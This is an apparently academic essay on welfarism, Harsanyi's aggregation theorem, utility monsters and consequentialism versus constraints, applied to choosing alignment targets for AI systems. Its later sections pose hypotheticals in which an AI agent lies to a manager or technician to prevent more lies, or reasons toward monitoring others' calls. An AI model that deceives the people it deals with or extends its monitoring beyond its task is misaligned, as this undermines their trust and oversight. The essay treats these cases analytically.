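Sen had already accepted that taking liberty seriously might mean rejecting the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. For him, then, the result identifies a drawback but doesn't refute anything. A developer who rewards honesty separately from user satisfaction is in the same position. Sometimes everyone affected would prefer a slightly dishonest answer and the system will still rank the honest one higher. The developer may reply that the separate reward is meant to do this. I think that reply is reasonable when the preferences are ill-informed or adapted to deprivation, because unanimity among such preferences matters little. It is much harder to defend when everyone knows the facts and has thought about them.

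### Counting rights as utility

A welfarist can avoid many of these objections by broadening what the utility numbers measure. The economist Peter Hammond revised the values attached to individuals to reflect rights, among other things, and still called the result "utility". The mathematics permits this, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) observe in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. The numbers could just as well summarise what people do and are, their life expectancy, or their opportunities. Blackorby and colleagues point out that capability-based targets, which measure what people are able to do and be, can be treated the same way.

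Redefinition does dissolve the paradox about the book. Each person could get 3 points for their favourite outcome, 2 for the next and 1 for the last, and then lose 3 if their wish about their own reading goes unmet. With Prude's score first, the outcome in which Prude reads changes from (2, 3) to (−1, 3), the one in which nobody reads changes from (3, 1) to (3, −2), and the one in which Lewd reads stays at (1, 2). Prude's reading no longer gives both of them a higher score than Lewd's reading, so the third step of the derivation fails. Lewd's reading now has the highest total, 3.

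But both of them still prefer that Prude read the book. The system now overrides a unanimous preference and reports that it has not, because "better for everyone" has changed meaning. Hammond himself says the new quantity may have little to do with what individuals prefer. The Pareto principle was persuasive because it seemed wrong to overrule what everybody wants, and that reason doesn't automatically apply to an index that somebody else has adjusted.

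The more a developer includes in the utility index, the less welfarism excludes. If every broken promise lowers the promisee's utility by definition, the same-utilities test can never use broken promises as a case against welfarism, because outcomes that differ in which promises are broken will also differ in utilities. However, breaking a promise to someone who has since died lowers the index only if events after death can affect how well a life went, and Blackorby and colleagues report that welfarists can take either view. A developer who calls a target welfarist should therefore say what the index includes and, ideally, how to measure it without first deciding which outcome is right.

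### What the critique of preference-based alignment is about

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is the fullest criticism of preferences as an alignment target. It challenges four theses, and only some of its arguments concern how to judge outcomes. Not all of it is therefore an attack on welfarism, though readers could easily take it that way.

The paper disputes the thesis that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, citing systematic biases, limited time and computing power, and values that people cannot put on a single scale. These are mainly objections to inferring preferences from behaviour, and a welfarist can accept them and look for better evidence. The point about a single scale is somewhat more fundamental, because a person who finds two outcomes incomparable has no definite number to enter in the utility vector. The paper also disputes the thesis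 that rational agents maximise expected utility. It argues that an AI system could have complete preferences within each task but treat outcomes as incomparable across tasks, which might remove its incentive to steer users towards easier tasks. This proposal is about how to build an agent and leaves open what makes outcomes good for people.

Welfarism enters through the thesis that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences adapt, drift and change by choice, that other people's expectations shape them, and that it is a mistake to identify someone's welfare with their preferences. These arguments count against preference welfarism, but a welfarist like Ng, who judges outcomes by people's welfare rather than their preferences, could accept nearly all of them. The paper suggests that an assistant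 should instead follow the norms of a good assistant, which include respecting the user's autonomy and refusing to harm others. Most of these norms govern what the assistant does rather than how outcomes are judged, so they are compatible with welfarism.

The remaining thesis is that aligning a system with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences. Most objections to it concern aggregation, the impossibility of computing an optimal plan for everyone, and the incentives of the companies that would have to build such a system, but one example is relevant to welfarism. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto, and offers two justifications for it. Respecting ownership whatever the effects on people's lives is incompatible with welfarism, but adopting the veto because everyone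 would prefer it once they understood its benefits and drawbacks is compatible.

The paper also observes that people who compare outputs for RLHF are usually not reporting what they want for themselves. Developers ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and call their replies "preferences". A rater who marks down a false answer that users would have enjoyed may be protecting those users' welfare, or may think an assistant should tell the truth regardless, but the reward model receives the same label in both cases.

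## Sum-ranking: adding utilities across people

A welfarist who has settled what the utilities measure still needs a way to rank outcomes that are better for some people and worse for others. A sum-ranker adds up everyone's utilities, so a given gain in utility counts the same whoever receives it and however well off they already are.

Other rules use the same utilities but rank outcomes differently. Suppose a system serving four people can give everyone a utility of 2, or give two of them 3 and the other two 1.

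| Rule | Score of (2, 2, 2, 2) | Score of (3, 3, 1, 1) | Equal utility that is as good as (3, 3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Priority-weighted sum (square roots) | 5.66 | 5.46 | 1.87 |
| Product | 16 | 9 | 1.73 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The priority-weighted sum applies a function, such as the square root, to each utility before adding. The function rises more and more slowly, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Using logarithms would give the same ranking as multiplying the utilities, if all the utilities are positive. Philosophers who favour priority weighting are called prioritarians.

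The last column uses representative utility, which *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) defines as the level that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as the actual outcome. It shows how much average utility could be given up for equality under each rule. Average utility in the unequal option is 2. An equal outcome would be just as good with 1.87 each under the square-root rule, and with 1 each under the minimum rule.

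### Comparing gains and comparing levels

A person's choices do not reveal the zero point or unit size of their utility scale. A developer who learns several people's utilities separately therefore has to decide how their scales correspond, and the four rules place different requirements on that decision.

The earlier states A and B have utilities (5, 5, 5) and (9, 5, 2), which total 15 and 16. If the developer adds 100 to the third person's utility in every state, the totals become 115 and 116, and B still ranks higher. If the developer instead halves the first person's utility in every state, the totals become 12.5 and 11.5, and A ranks higher. So sum-ranking requires a common unit, which makes differences in utility comparable between people, but not a common zero. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Someone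 who wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most has to compare how much each friend would gain, but can ignore which friend is happier overall.

Unlike the sum, the minimum requires comparing people's utility levels to identify the worst-off person. It ranks A higher, but adding 100 to the third person's utility in both options produces a tie. The product doesn't require a common unit, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product. It does require a meaningful zero for each person, because adding 10 to the third person's utility changes the products from 125 and 90 to 375 and 540, which reverses the ranking. The square-root rule requires both a common unit and a meaningful zero.

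Avoiding these comparisons is not a neutral choice for a welfarist developer. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain that a ranking of utility vectors made without them must follow one person's utility and ignore everyone else's if it is continuous, always favours an outcome that is better for everybody, and gives no utility level a special meaning.

Sceptics doubt that anyone can compare different people's utilities, since we have direct access only to our own minds. Harsanyi replies that people's utilities differ because of their genes, education and experience, so a single set of psychological laws should determine how much utility anyone gets from a given situation. We know these laws poorly and will make mistakes, but even mistaken comparisons are meaningful. He admits that we may be unable to settle some cases, such as whether admirers of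 very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

Blackorby and colleagues show that both levels and differences of utility can be compared across people if everyone's utility is 0 for a life that is neutral for them and 1 for an excellent one. Rescaling each user's ratings to run from 0 to 1 also fixes two points, but it is much cruder. If one user gives their worst rating to a dull answer and another gives theirs to a ruinous one, rescaling treats the two answers as equally bad.

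The choice of rule also depends on which comparisons of utility between people are possible. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by the economist Eric Maskin for groups of at least three people. It assumes that utility levels and differences can be compared between people, but that no particular number has a special meaning. Under these assumptions, adding utilities is the only way to produce a ranking that is continuous, treats people impartially, favours any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect.

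The square-root rule fails because its rankings depend on where zero is set. It ranks (1.9, 1.9) above (3, 1), but if everyone's utility rises by 10, it ranks (13, 11) above (11.9, 11.9). A prioritarian must therefore say what a utility of zero means, while a sum-ranker comparing outcomes for a fixed group doesn't need to.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick mostly took adding for granted. John Harsanyi gave an argument for it in 1955 by considering choices whose results are uncertain. His theorem has three premises:

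1. Each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the theory ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of their utilities.
2. The overall ranking, which says which prospects are better all things considered, obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle applied before anyone knows how things will turn out, or *ex ante*.

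It follows that the overall ranking orders prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person. If the third premise is weakened to cover only prospects that are better for everybody, some of the weights can be zero.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut has a utility of 0. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, meaning that she is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the overall scale, the outcome scores 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

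1. Consider two ways of using a coin. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall.
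3. By expected utility theory, each toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. Two coconuts are worth 0, so the value of "apple and strawberry" must equal the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".
4. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the overall ranking has to follow Ann's. Her apple is therefore worth 0.6 of what a banana for her alone would be worth. Call that value *w*. Similarly, Bob's strawberry is worth 0.5 of *v*, the value of a banana for him alone.
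5. So "apple and strawberry" is worth 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*, a weighted sum of their utilities.

An egalitarian should object at step 2. The joint toss gives both people something they like or leaves both with coconuts, whereas the split toss always leaves exactly one of them with a coconut. This difference doesn't matter under the *ex ante* Pareto principle, which applies to each person's chances separately.

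### What this means for a system that serves a group

Sen separates sum-ranking from welfarism and consequentialism. A developer who accepts the other two can choose freely between the sum, the product and the minimum if the system knows how each choice will turn out. But under uncertainty, a system that maximises expected utility for a group and respects unanimous preferences has to use a weighted sum.

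Suppose a system can give two people a utility of 1.9 each, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 3 and the other 1. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 2, so both prefer it. A system that maximises the expected sum also chooses the toss, because 4 is more than 3.8. A system that maximises the expected minimum chooses 1.9 each, because the toss always leaves one person with 1. Systems that use the product (3 against 3.61) or the square-root rule (2.73 against 2.76) also choose 1.9 each, so all three go against what both people prefer.

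*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. It warns that adding a term for equality to the AI's utility function risks a choice "that humanity unanimously disagrees with". It also claims that equality is good only because people are risk averse, which their utility functions already reflect. This second claim doesn't follow from the theorem, because someone can dislike inequality between other people without being cautious about their own prospects. The theorem shows only that building this dislike into an expected-utility maximiser risks a choice that everyone disagrees with.

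Developers who want to keep a concern for equality have two main options. The first is to stop requiring the system to maximise expected utility and have it rank prospects by, say, the lowest expected utility that anyone faces. This system accepts the coin toss, because the lowest expected utility is 2 with the toss and 1.9 without it. But if it can still reverse its choice after the coin lands, it compares (3, 1) with (1.9, 1.9) and cancels the result, because 1 is less than 1.9. Unless the system can commit to its earlier choice, it will keep making plans that it later abandons.

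The alternative is to keep expected utility and give up the *ex ante* Pareto principle, so that the system maximises the expected minimum and declines the toss. Its defenders can say that the two people's agreement carries little weight, because one of them is certain to lose and would then rather have had 1.9, and both favour the toss only because they don't know who that will be. This reply is reasonable when a system makes one large, irreversible choice, but less convincing when it makes thousands of small, independent ones. Gains and losses then tend to even out, and nearly everyone ends up worse off under the cautious policy.

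The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose two business partners can split their profits for a utility of 2 each, or sign a contract that gives 3 to whoever sells more and nothing to the other. If each is 80% sure of winning, each expects 2.4 from the contract and wants to sign it. They cannot both be right, and if the system gives them even chances, the contract's expected utility is only 1.5 for each. Overruling them looks much better here than in the coin toss. Blackorby and colleagues note that theorems of this kind become impossibility results if individual probabilities can differ. A developer therefore has to decide whether the system should respect agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs.

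### The weights

The theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count. If Ann's scale ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, dividing her weight by ten would leave every ranking unchanged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always choose scales that already include the weights, so the weighted sum looks like an unweighted one, but this doesn't make the people count equally. A company could give paying customers ten times the weight of everyone else and still satisfy all three premises.

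Equal weights need a further argument. Blackorby and colleagues derive them by assuming that the utilities already measure well-being in comparable units and by adding anonymity, the condition that rules out favouring particular people. Most people would accept anonymity for a public service, but the assumption about units brings back the problem of interpersonal comparison. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't show a developer how to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

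### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* sets out the case with two patients who need the same kidney equally. Each would have a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it, so giving it to either patient yields a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which also adds up to 1. Harsanyi's premises imply that the toss is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient, but many people think it is fairer and therefore better.

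Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the conflict to state dominance, which says that two prospects are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world. If the coin lands heads, patient 1 gets the kidney under both policies. If it lands tails, patient 2 gets it under one policy and patient 1 under the other, and these outcomes are equally good. State dominance therefore implies that the two policies are equally good.

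Replacing the sum with another rule doesn't help. The minimum and the product are both 0 in each outcome, and the square-root rule gives 1 in each. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that no theory can favour the toss if it values each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines these values.

The philosopher John Broome replied that receiving a kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving one through favouritism. A developer could therefore give the fair outcome a higher value. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description but doubt that this is enough, because somebody still has to say exactly how to redescribe them without contradiction. The redescription is also compatible with welfarism only if unfair treatment makes a patient's life go worse.

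Anyone who thinks the toss is better also has to explain why it should happen only once. When the coin has landed and patient 1 is about to receive the kidney, a second toss would again give both patients an even chance. The natural answer is that patient 2 has already had a fair chance, but a system can give this answer only if its target takes past chances into account. *Ex ante* fairness is hard to fit into expected utility theory even in weak forms, as *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows by proving that very weak versions conflict with the independence axiom. (This axiom says that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others should not change which is better.)

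Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to give up expected utility theory for individuals as well. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, perhaps because hope is valuable, then tossing a coin between two patients produces more total utility than giving the kidney to one of them outright. On this view, Diamond's example undermines Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities but is compatible with adding them.

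### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. In a 1977 reply, Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*).

The numbers in the theorem, which economists call von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, come from people's attitudes to gambles. If Ann is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, her number for a strawberry is 0.5. Perhaps a strawberry does her exactly half as much good as a banana, or perhaps it does her less than half as much good and she dislikes risk. The theorem holds either way, but utilitarians want to add up how much people benefit.

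The difference can change which outcome a system chooses. Suppose that everyone is cautious, so that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Under Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, the system then adds up the square roots of well-being. It would prefer giving four people a well-being of 2 each to giving two of them 3 and two of them 1, although total well-being is 8 either way. In terms of well-being, this system is prioritarian. Weymark's version of the objection is that expected utility theory does not single out one way of numbering the outcomes as the true one, so the linear form of Harsanyi's formula has no significance of its own.

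In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), Greaves defends Harsanyi. She doubts the objection's assumption that "well-being" already had a precise numerical meaning, independent of gambles, from which the theorem's numbers might differ. She compares the case to describing the size of cubic packages. Everyone can say which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, surface area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. If "twice as much well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory, Harsanyi neither made a mistake nor changed the subject. He chose one permissible meaning and showed that, if his premises are true, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true on that meaning.

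Greaves holds this view of the word "well-being" tentatively. She grants that the critics would be right if the word referred to an independent scale, such as one that counts the distinguishable steps between states of pleasure. She also accepts the separate complaint that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

For AI systems, the dispute matters most when a developer has a measure of well-being other than choices under risk. If a target defines utility as preference satisfaction and infers it from those choices, there may be no other scale to compare it with. A developer who asks people how happy they are does have another scale, and whether it matches their attitudes to gambles is an empirical question.

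Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen while granting that an independent scale of well-being exists. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being, and assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. Given some technical conditions, they prove that each person's well-being must then be a straight-line function of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Anyone else who accepts the premises must therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

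The proof depends mainly on the assumption about gambles. That assumption is false in the square-root example, because no ranking can add up well-being when outcomes are certain, obey expected utility theory, and also respect everyone's cautious preferences. The proof shows that a utilitarian with an independent scale of well-being must give up one of these three commitments if people are cautious about well-being itself.

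### Separate persons

Some objections to adding would remain even if every number measured well-being perfectly. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person can sensibly have a painful operation now to feel better later. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if everybody's gains and losses belonged to a single life. In the move from (5, 5, 5) to (9, 5, 2), the person who loses 3 gets nothing in return, even though somebody else gains 4. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own later good, only different people with their own lives.

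A utilitarian can reply that Harsanyi's argument starts with a separate ranking for each person and requires the overall ranking to respect them all. This answers the charge that utilitarians can justify adding utilities only by treating society as one big person, but it doesn't help the person who drops from 5 to 2.

Other rules also allow uncompensated losses. Suppose a million people each have a utility of 100, and a change to a system would raise each of them by 0.001 but lower one more person from 100 to 1. The gains total about 1,000 and the loss is 99, so a sum-ranker approves. Under the square-root rule, the gains total about 50 and the loss is 9. The product also rises, to more than 200 times its old value. Only someone who ranks by the minimum would reject the change. But they would also accept lowering a million people from 100 to 2, without compensation, to raise one person from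 1 to 1.1.

Rawls's objection therefore applies to nearly any rule that lets one person's gain justify another's loss, and anyone who raises it only against summing needs to explain why the sum's trade-offs are worse. Nozick went further and concluded that people have rights against being used for one another's benefit. These rights restrict how anyone may act as well as how to rank outcomes, so changing the social welfare function would not answer his objection.

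### Indifference to distribution

Sum-ranking also treats (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 1, 1) as equally good, which many people find hard to accept. This objection is narrower, because the other three rules all rank the equal option higher.

Utilitarians often suspect that the intuition is really about money, which usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. People may have the intuition partly because it takes some effort to imagine utilities that already account for this effect. A critic can still insist on the example as described, since the numbers are supposed to include everything that makes the four lives go well or badly.

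The better reply is the coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3). If a system maximises the expected score of any impartial rule that ranks (2, 2) above (3, 1), it will sometimes refuse a gamble that everybody wants. Critics can keep their rule if they accept this. Otherwise they must let the system depart from expected utility theory, which may make its plans unstable.

### The utility monster

Nozick also imagined a utility monster, a being that gets far more utility out of any resource than others lose by giving it up. A sum-ranker would have to give everyone's resources to the monster. Suppose a system divides 12 hours of computing time between Ann, who gets a utility of 1 from each hour, and Max, who gets 10. To maximize the sum, the system would have to give Max all 12 hours.

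| Rule | Hours for Ann | Hours for Max | Utilities (Ann, Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 12 | (0, 120) |
| Priority-weighted sum (square roots) | 1.1 | 10.9 | (1.1, 109.1) |
| Product | 6 | 6 | (6, 60) |
| Minimum | 10.9 | 1.1 | (10.9, 10.9) |

Giving priority to the worse off barely helps Ann under the square-root rule, although a function that flattens faster would help her more. The product rule divides the time equally because its result does not depend on the size of each person's unit, so it would do the same if Max needed the time to relieve terrible pain and Ann wanted it for a game. The minimum rule protects Ann from Max but creates a different utility monster, someone who gains very little from each hour. If Max got only 0.1 from each hour, he would receive 10.9 of the 12 hours, and both people would have a utility of 1.1.

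Utilitarians reply that real people are not like this, since most resources do less good the more of them someone already has. Derek Parfit added in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot really imagine a life millions of times more worth living than our own, so our reactions to the example may be unreliable. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) changes the case so that the monster starts out in immense suffering, which small sacrifices by others would relieve. Helping it then seems much more reasonable, which suggests that people object more to enriching someone already well off than to giving resources to whoever gains most. This explains the intuition well, but it supports prioritarianism at least as much as sum-ranking.

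The reply about real people also depends on measuring utility correctly. If a system sets one user's scale ten times too high, or if users learn that exaggerated complaints bring more attention, adding utilities will direct resources to those users as it would to a utility monster.

### When only one person counts

With a single person, the sum, the product and the minimum all equal that person's utility, so nobody needs to compare scales or choose weights. Rawls's comparison with a painful operation is accurate here, because the same person bears the loss and receives the gain that justifies it. The objections based on indifference to distribution, Diamond's coin toss and the utility monster don't apply, since each requires at least two people.

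The square-root rule is a partial exception. It ranks outcomes that are certain as the person does, but a system that maximises the expected square root will be more cautious than they are. The person would take an even chance of utility 3 or 1 over a certain 1.9, and the system would refuse it. Giving priority to the worse off makes little sense as a reason for this caution, because only one person is involved.

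These objections don't apply when only one person's utility counts, even though the system may affect others. An assistant that gives its user a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 will accept any loss to others for the smallest gain to the user. Those others can reasonably complain, but their complaint is about being left out of the sum.

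## Consequentialism: choosing acts by their outcomes

Someone who ranks outcomes by total utility has not yet decided how to act. They can agree that (9, 5, 2) is better than (5, 5, 5) and still refuse to lie to bring it about. Consequentialism rules this out by making the ranking of acts copy the ranking of outcomes:

act *a* is at least as good a choice as act *b* exactly when the outcome of *a* is at least as good as the outcome of *b*.

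When results are uncertain, prospects replace outcomes. Sen and Williams describe consequentialism as a theory of correct action, and trace the word to a 1958 article by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The theory needs a separate theory of value to supply the ranking. That theory of value could rank outcomes by total happiness or by the number of surviving languages without changing the formula.

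### What the claim leaves open

The formula ranks acts but doesn't settle how far down the ranking an agent may go. A maximiser must take the top act, while a satisficer may take any act whose outcome is good enough. If the bar is a total utility of 15, a satisficer may stay at state A, which has 15, even when an honest route leads to state B, which has 16. The consequentialist constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* allows satisficing, along with a "scalar" version in which rightness comes in degrees. Lowering the bar helps with the fear that a system will use all its resources to gain the last fraction of a point, but it doesn't answer an objection to lying. If the bar is 15.5, the satisficer has to reach B, and it will lie if there is no honest route.

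Consequentialism is also different from having coherent preferences. Expected utility theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other but doesn't limit what they are about. An agent can consistently prefer staying honest with (5, 5, 5) to lying and getting (9, 5, 2). Conversely, a consequentialist may be unable to compare some outcomes. Sen and Williams discuss agents who care about several things and rank one outcome above another only if it is no worse in any respect and better in at least one. This leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and Sen and Williams suggest that such an agent may choose any option that isn't inferior to another. Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them, should have eaten either one, since eating neither was clearly worse.

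Writers on AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call a system "consequentialist" if it selects actions because it predicts that they will lead to particular results. A chess program qualifies without holding a moral theory, because the term describes how a system chooses actions, whatever its goal. Such a system can still follow a rule against lying, by discarding every plan that contains a lie and choosing the best of the rest. A developer can also judge a simple spam filter purely by its results, although the filter does no planning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes an argument about capable systems whose objectives score results and ignore actions. That argument would still apply if the objective scored results by respect for rights instead of by utility.

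### Fewer lies, or none of one's own

Suppose an AI agent at a travel company learns that five sales agents at a partner firm are each about to lie to a different customer by saying that a cancelled tour will go ahead. The partner firm's manager has ignored the AI's honest warnings, and the AI can stop the calls only by falsely telling her that the phone system needs urgent repairs. All six lies would be equally serious, and nothing else important differs.

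An agent with the goal of minimising lies tells this one, while an agent under an agent-relative constraint against lying refuses.

A goal of minimising one's own lies falls between the two, and another case is needed to distinguish it from the constraint. Suppose the agent foresees that a faulty update will make it tell five lies tomorrow, and that telling a technician one lie today would stop the update.

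| Target | One lie prevents five by others | One lie prevents five of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise everyone's lies | lies | lies |
| Minimise its own lies | refuses | lies |
| Constraint against lying | refuses | refuses |

A developer who tries to constrain a system against lying can easily give it the goal of minimising its own lies instead. Suppose each lie deducts 10 points of reward, and lying now would prevent the system from telling five lies later. Lying now loses 10 points instead of 50, so the system lies, unless it discounts the future very steeply. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points doesn't help, because the total penalty for the later lies grows in proportion. To get the constraint, the developer has to remove lying from the system's options at every step, so that no later gain can count in favour of a lie.

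If the agent and the five sales agents are copies of the same model, it is unclear whether the sales agents' lies count as the agent's own. An agent that minimises its own lies must settle this before it can act, but an agent under the constraint refuses to lie either way.

The deontological constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* imposes constraints of this kind. (Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.) It justifies them by a duty to keep one's own moral agency "untainted". But that duty supports minimising one's own lies at least as well, since five lies tomorrow would presumably taint an agent more than one today. Another article of the constitution allows for "threshold exceptions in catastrophic circumstances", although the first article denies that good outcomes ever justify a violation. The text therefore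 gives no definite answer on whether a model trained on it may lie to prevent a catastrophe.

Thresholds make constraints less alarming, but it is hard to justify where to put them. If an agent refuses to lie to prevent 1,000 lies but agrees at 1,001, we need a reason why one more lie makes the difference. A rule against helping anyone build a weapon also needs a cut-off for risk, because almost any chemistry question has some chance of coming from an attacker. Suppose the cut-off is 5%, and two unrelated requests each carry a 4% risk. The system may answer either one alone, but the chance that at least one comes from an attacker is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule seems to forbid answering both. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty for absolute prohibitions in 2006. A consequentialist avoids it by weighing each risk against the benefit of answering.

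### Integrity

Bernard Williams made the best-known case against consequentialism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), using two stories. In the first, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job researching it. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. In the second, Jim arrives in a small town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

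A utilitarian tells George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought this was wrong about George but probably right about Jim. He objected that utilitarians find both answers obvious, because they hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a view he called negative responsibility. On this view, George's opposition to such weapons is one more preference to add to the sum, and he must set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that acting against it would produce a better total. Williams argued that this attacks a person's integrity by separating their actions from the convictions they should express.

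Williams argued that a utilitarian who simply counts Jim's distress as a bad outcome misunderstands it. Jim is distressed because he thinks he may be doing something wrong. If the utilitarian is right, that thought is mistaken and his distress is mere squeamishness.

Jim's case also shows that Williams was attacking consequentialism rather than welfarism or sum-ranking. If we leave Jim's own feelings aside, shooting is better for nineteen captives and no worse for the twentieth, who would have died anyway. It therefore produces the better outcome whether one adds up utilities or uses leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off. Someone who rejects welfarism and counts murders instead also prefers one to twenty. So changing the theory of value doesn't remove the pressure on Jim to shoot. Sen and Williams likewise tie utilitarianism's neglect of integrity to its consequentialism, but they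 say that Kantians share its neglect of personal attachments.

Peter Railton replied in 1984 that a consequentialist can want people to have deep commitments and act on them without calculating, because such lives go better. Consequentialism then intrudes far less on everyday life. But the justification for George's commitment still depends on its results, so he ought to become a different sort of person if that would do more good.

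How far this applies to an AI system depends on whether it has convictions that need protecting. The virtue-based constitution in the 2026 experiment assumes something similar, since it makes the assistant's own "rational flourishing" its ultimate good. Most developers would worry more about negative responsibility. If the travel company's agent is responsible for every lie it could prevent, it has a reason to monitor the partner firm's calls and everyone else's.

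Negative responsibility also lets other people manipulate an agent with threats. The captain gets Jim to consider killing by threatening to do worse, and anyone who credibly threatens to tell five lies can make a lie-minimising agent tell one. Such threats don't work on an agent with a constraint against the act demanded. A consequentialist can answer that a system known for giving in attracts more threats, so refusing them all may have the best results in the long run. That may well be true, but it is a reason to train the system to follow a rule.

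### The charge of paradox

Robert Nozick noticed an objection to constraints while defending them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If lies are so bad that an agent must not tell one, it seems irrational to forbid a lie that would leave fewer lies in the world. Samuel Scheffler developed this objection in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He defended a permission to give one's own projects extra weight, so that people don't always have to produce the best outcome. But he could find no satisfactory rationale for forbidding them to produce it when they want to.

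Defenders of constraints reply that the objection assumes a constraint exists to reduce the number of violations. The travel agent's reason not to lie may instead concern the manager. Lying to her would use her trust as a tool and wrong her whatever happened elsewhere. The five customers' complaint is against the sales agents who deceive them. On this view, an agent that refuses to lie does not fail when more lies are told as a result, because its goal was never to reduce the number of lies.

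This reply shows that constraints are consistent, but it does less to explain why the manager's claim not to be deceived should take priority over the claims of five people who need protection from deception. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel proposed that constraints give everyone a valuable status. If it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings, each of us has an inviolability that we would lack if it were permissible, even if more of us end up dead. Shelly Kagan objected that the same rule lowers a different status, which depends on how much others may do to save us. Deciding which status matters more seems to require already knowing whether constraints are justified.

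People who deal with AI systems have a more practical reason to want constraints. The manager can trust a system's message about the phones if she knows that it never lies. If it lies whenever it calculates that this will reduce lying overall, she has to know what it believes about the rest of the world before she can trust the message. But this benefit is itself a consequence, so it is a reason to give systems a constraint but doesn't show that lying to prevent five lies is wrong in itself.

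### Sen's broad consequentialism

Sen criticised utilitarianism mainly for what it counts as a good outcome, and wanted to keep much of the consequentialist method. In "Rights and Agency" (1982), he described a case in which a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. His friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into another man's room to find out where Ali has gone. A welfarist might not condemn the beating if the gang is large and enjoys it enough. Someone who treats rights purely as constraints condemns it, but also forbids Donna to break in. Sen thought both were wrong and proposed counting violations of rights as bad features of an outcome. Ali's injury is then much worse than the intrusion, so Donna may break in to prevent it.

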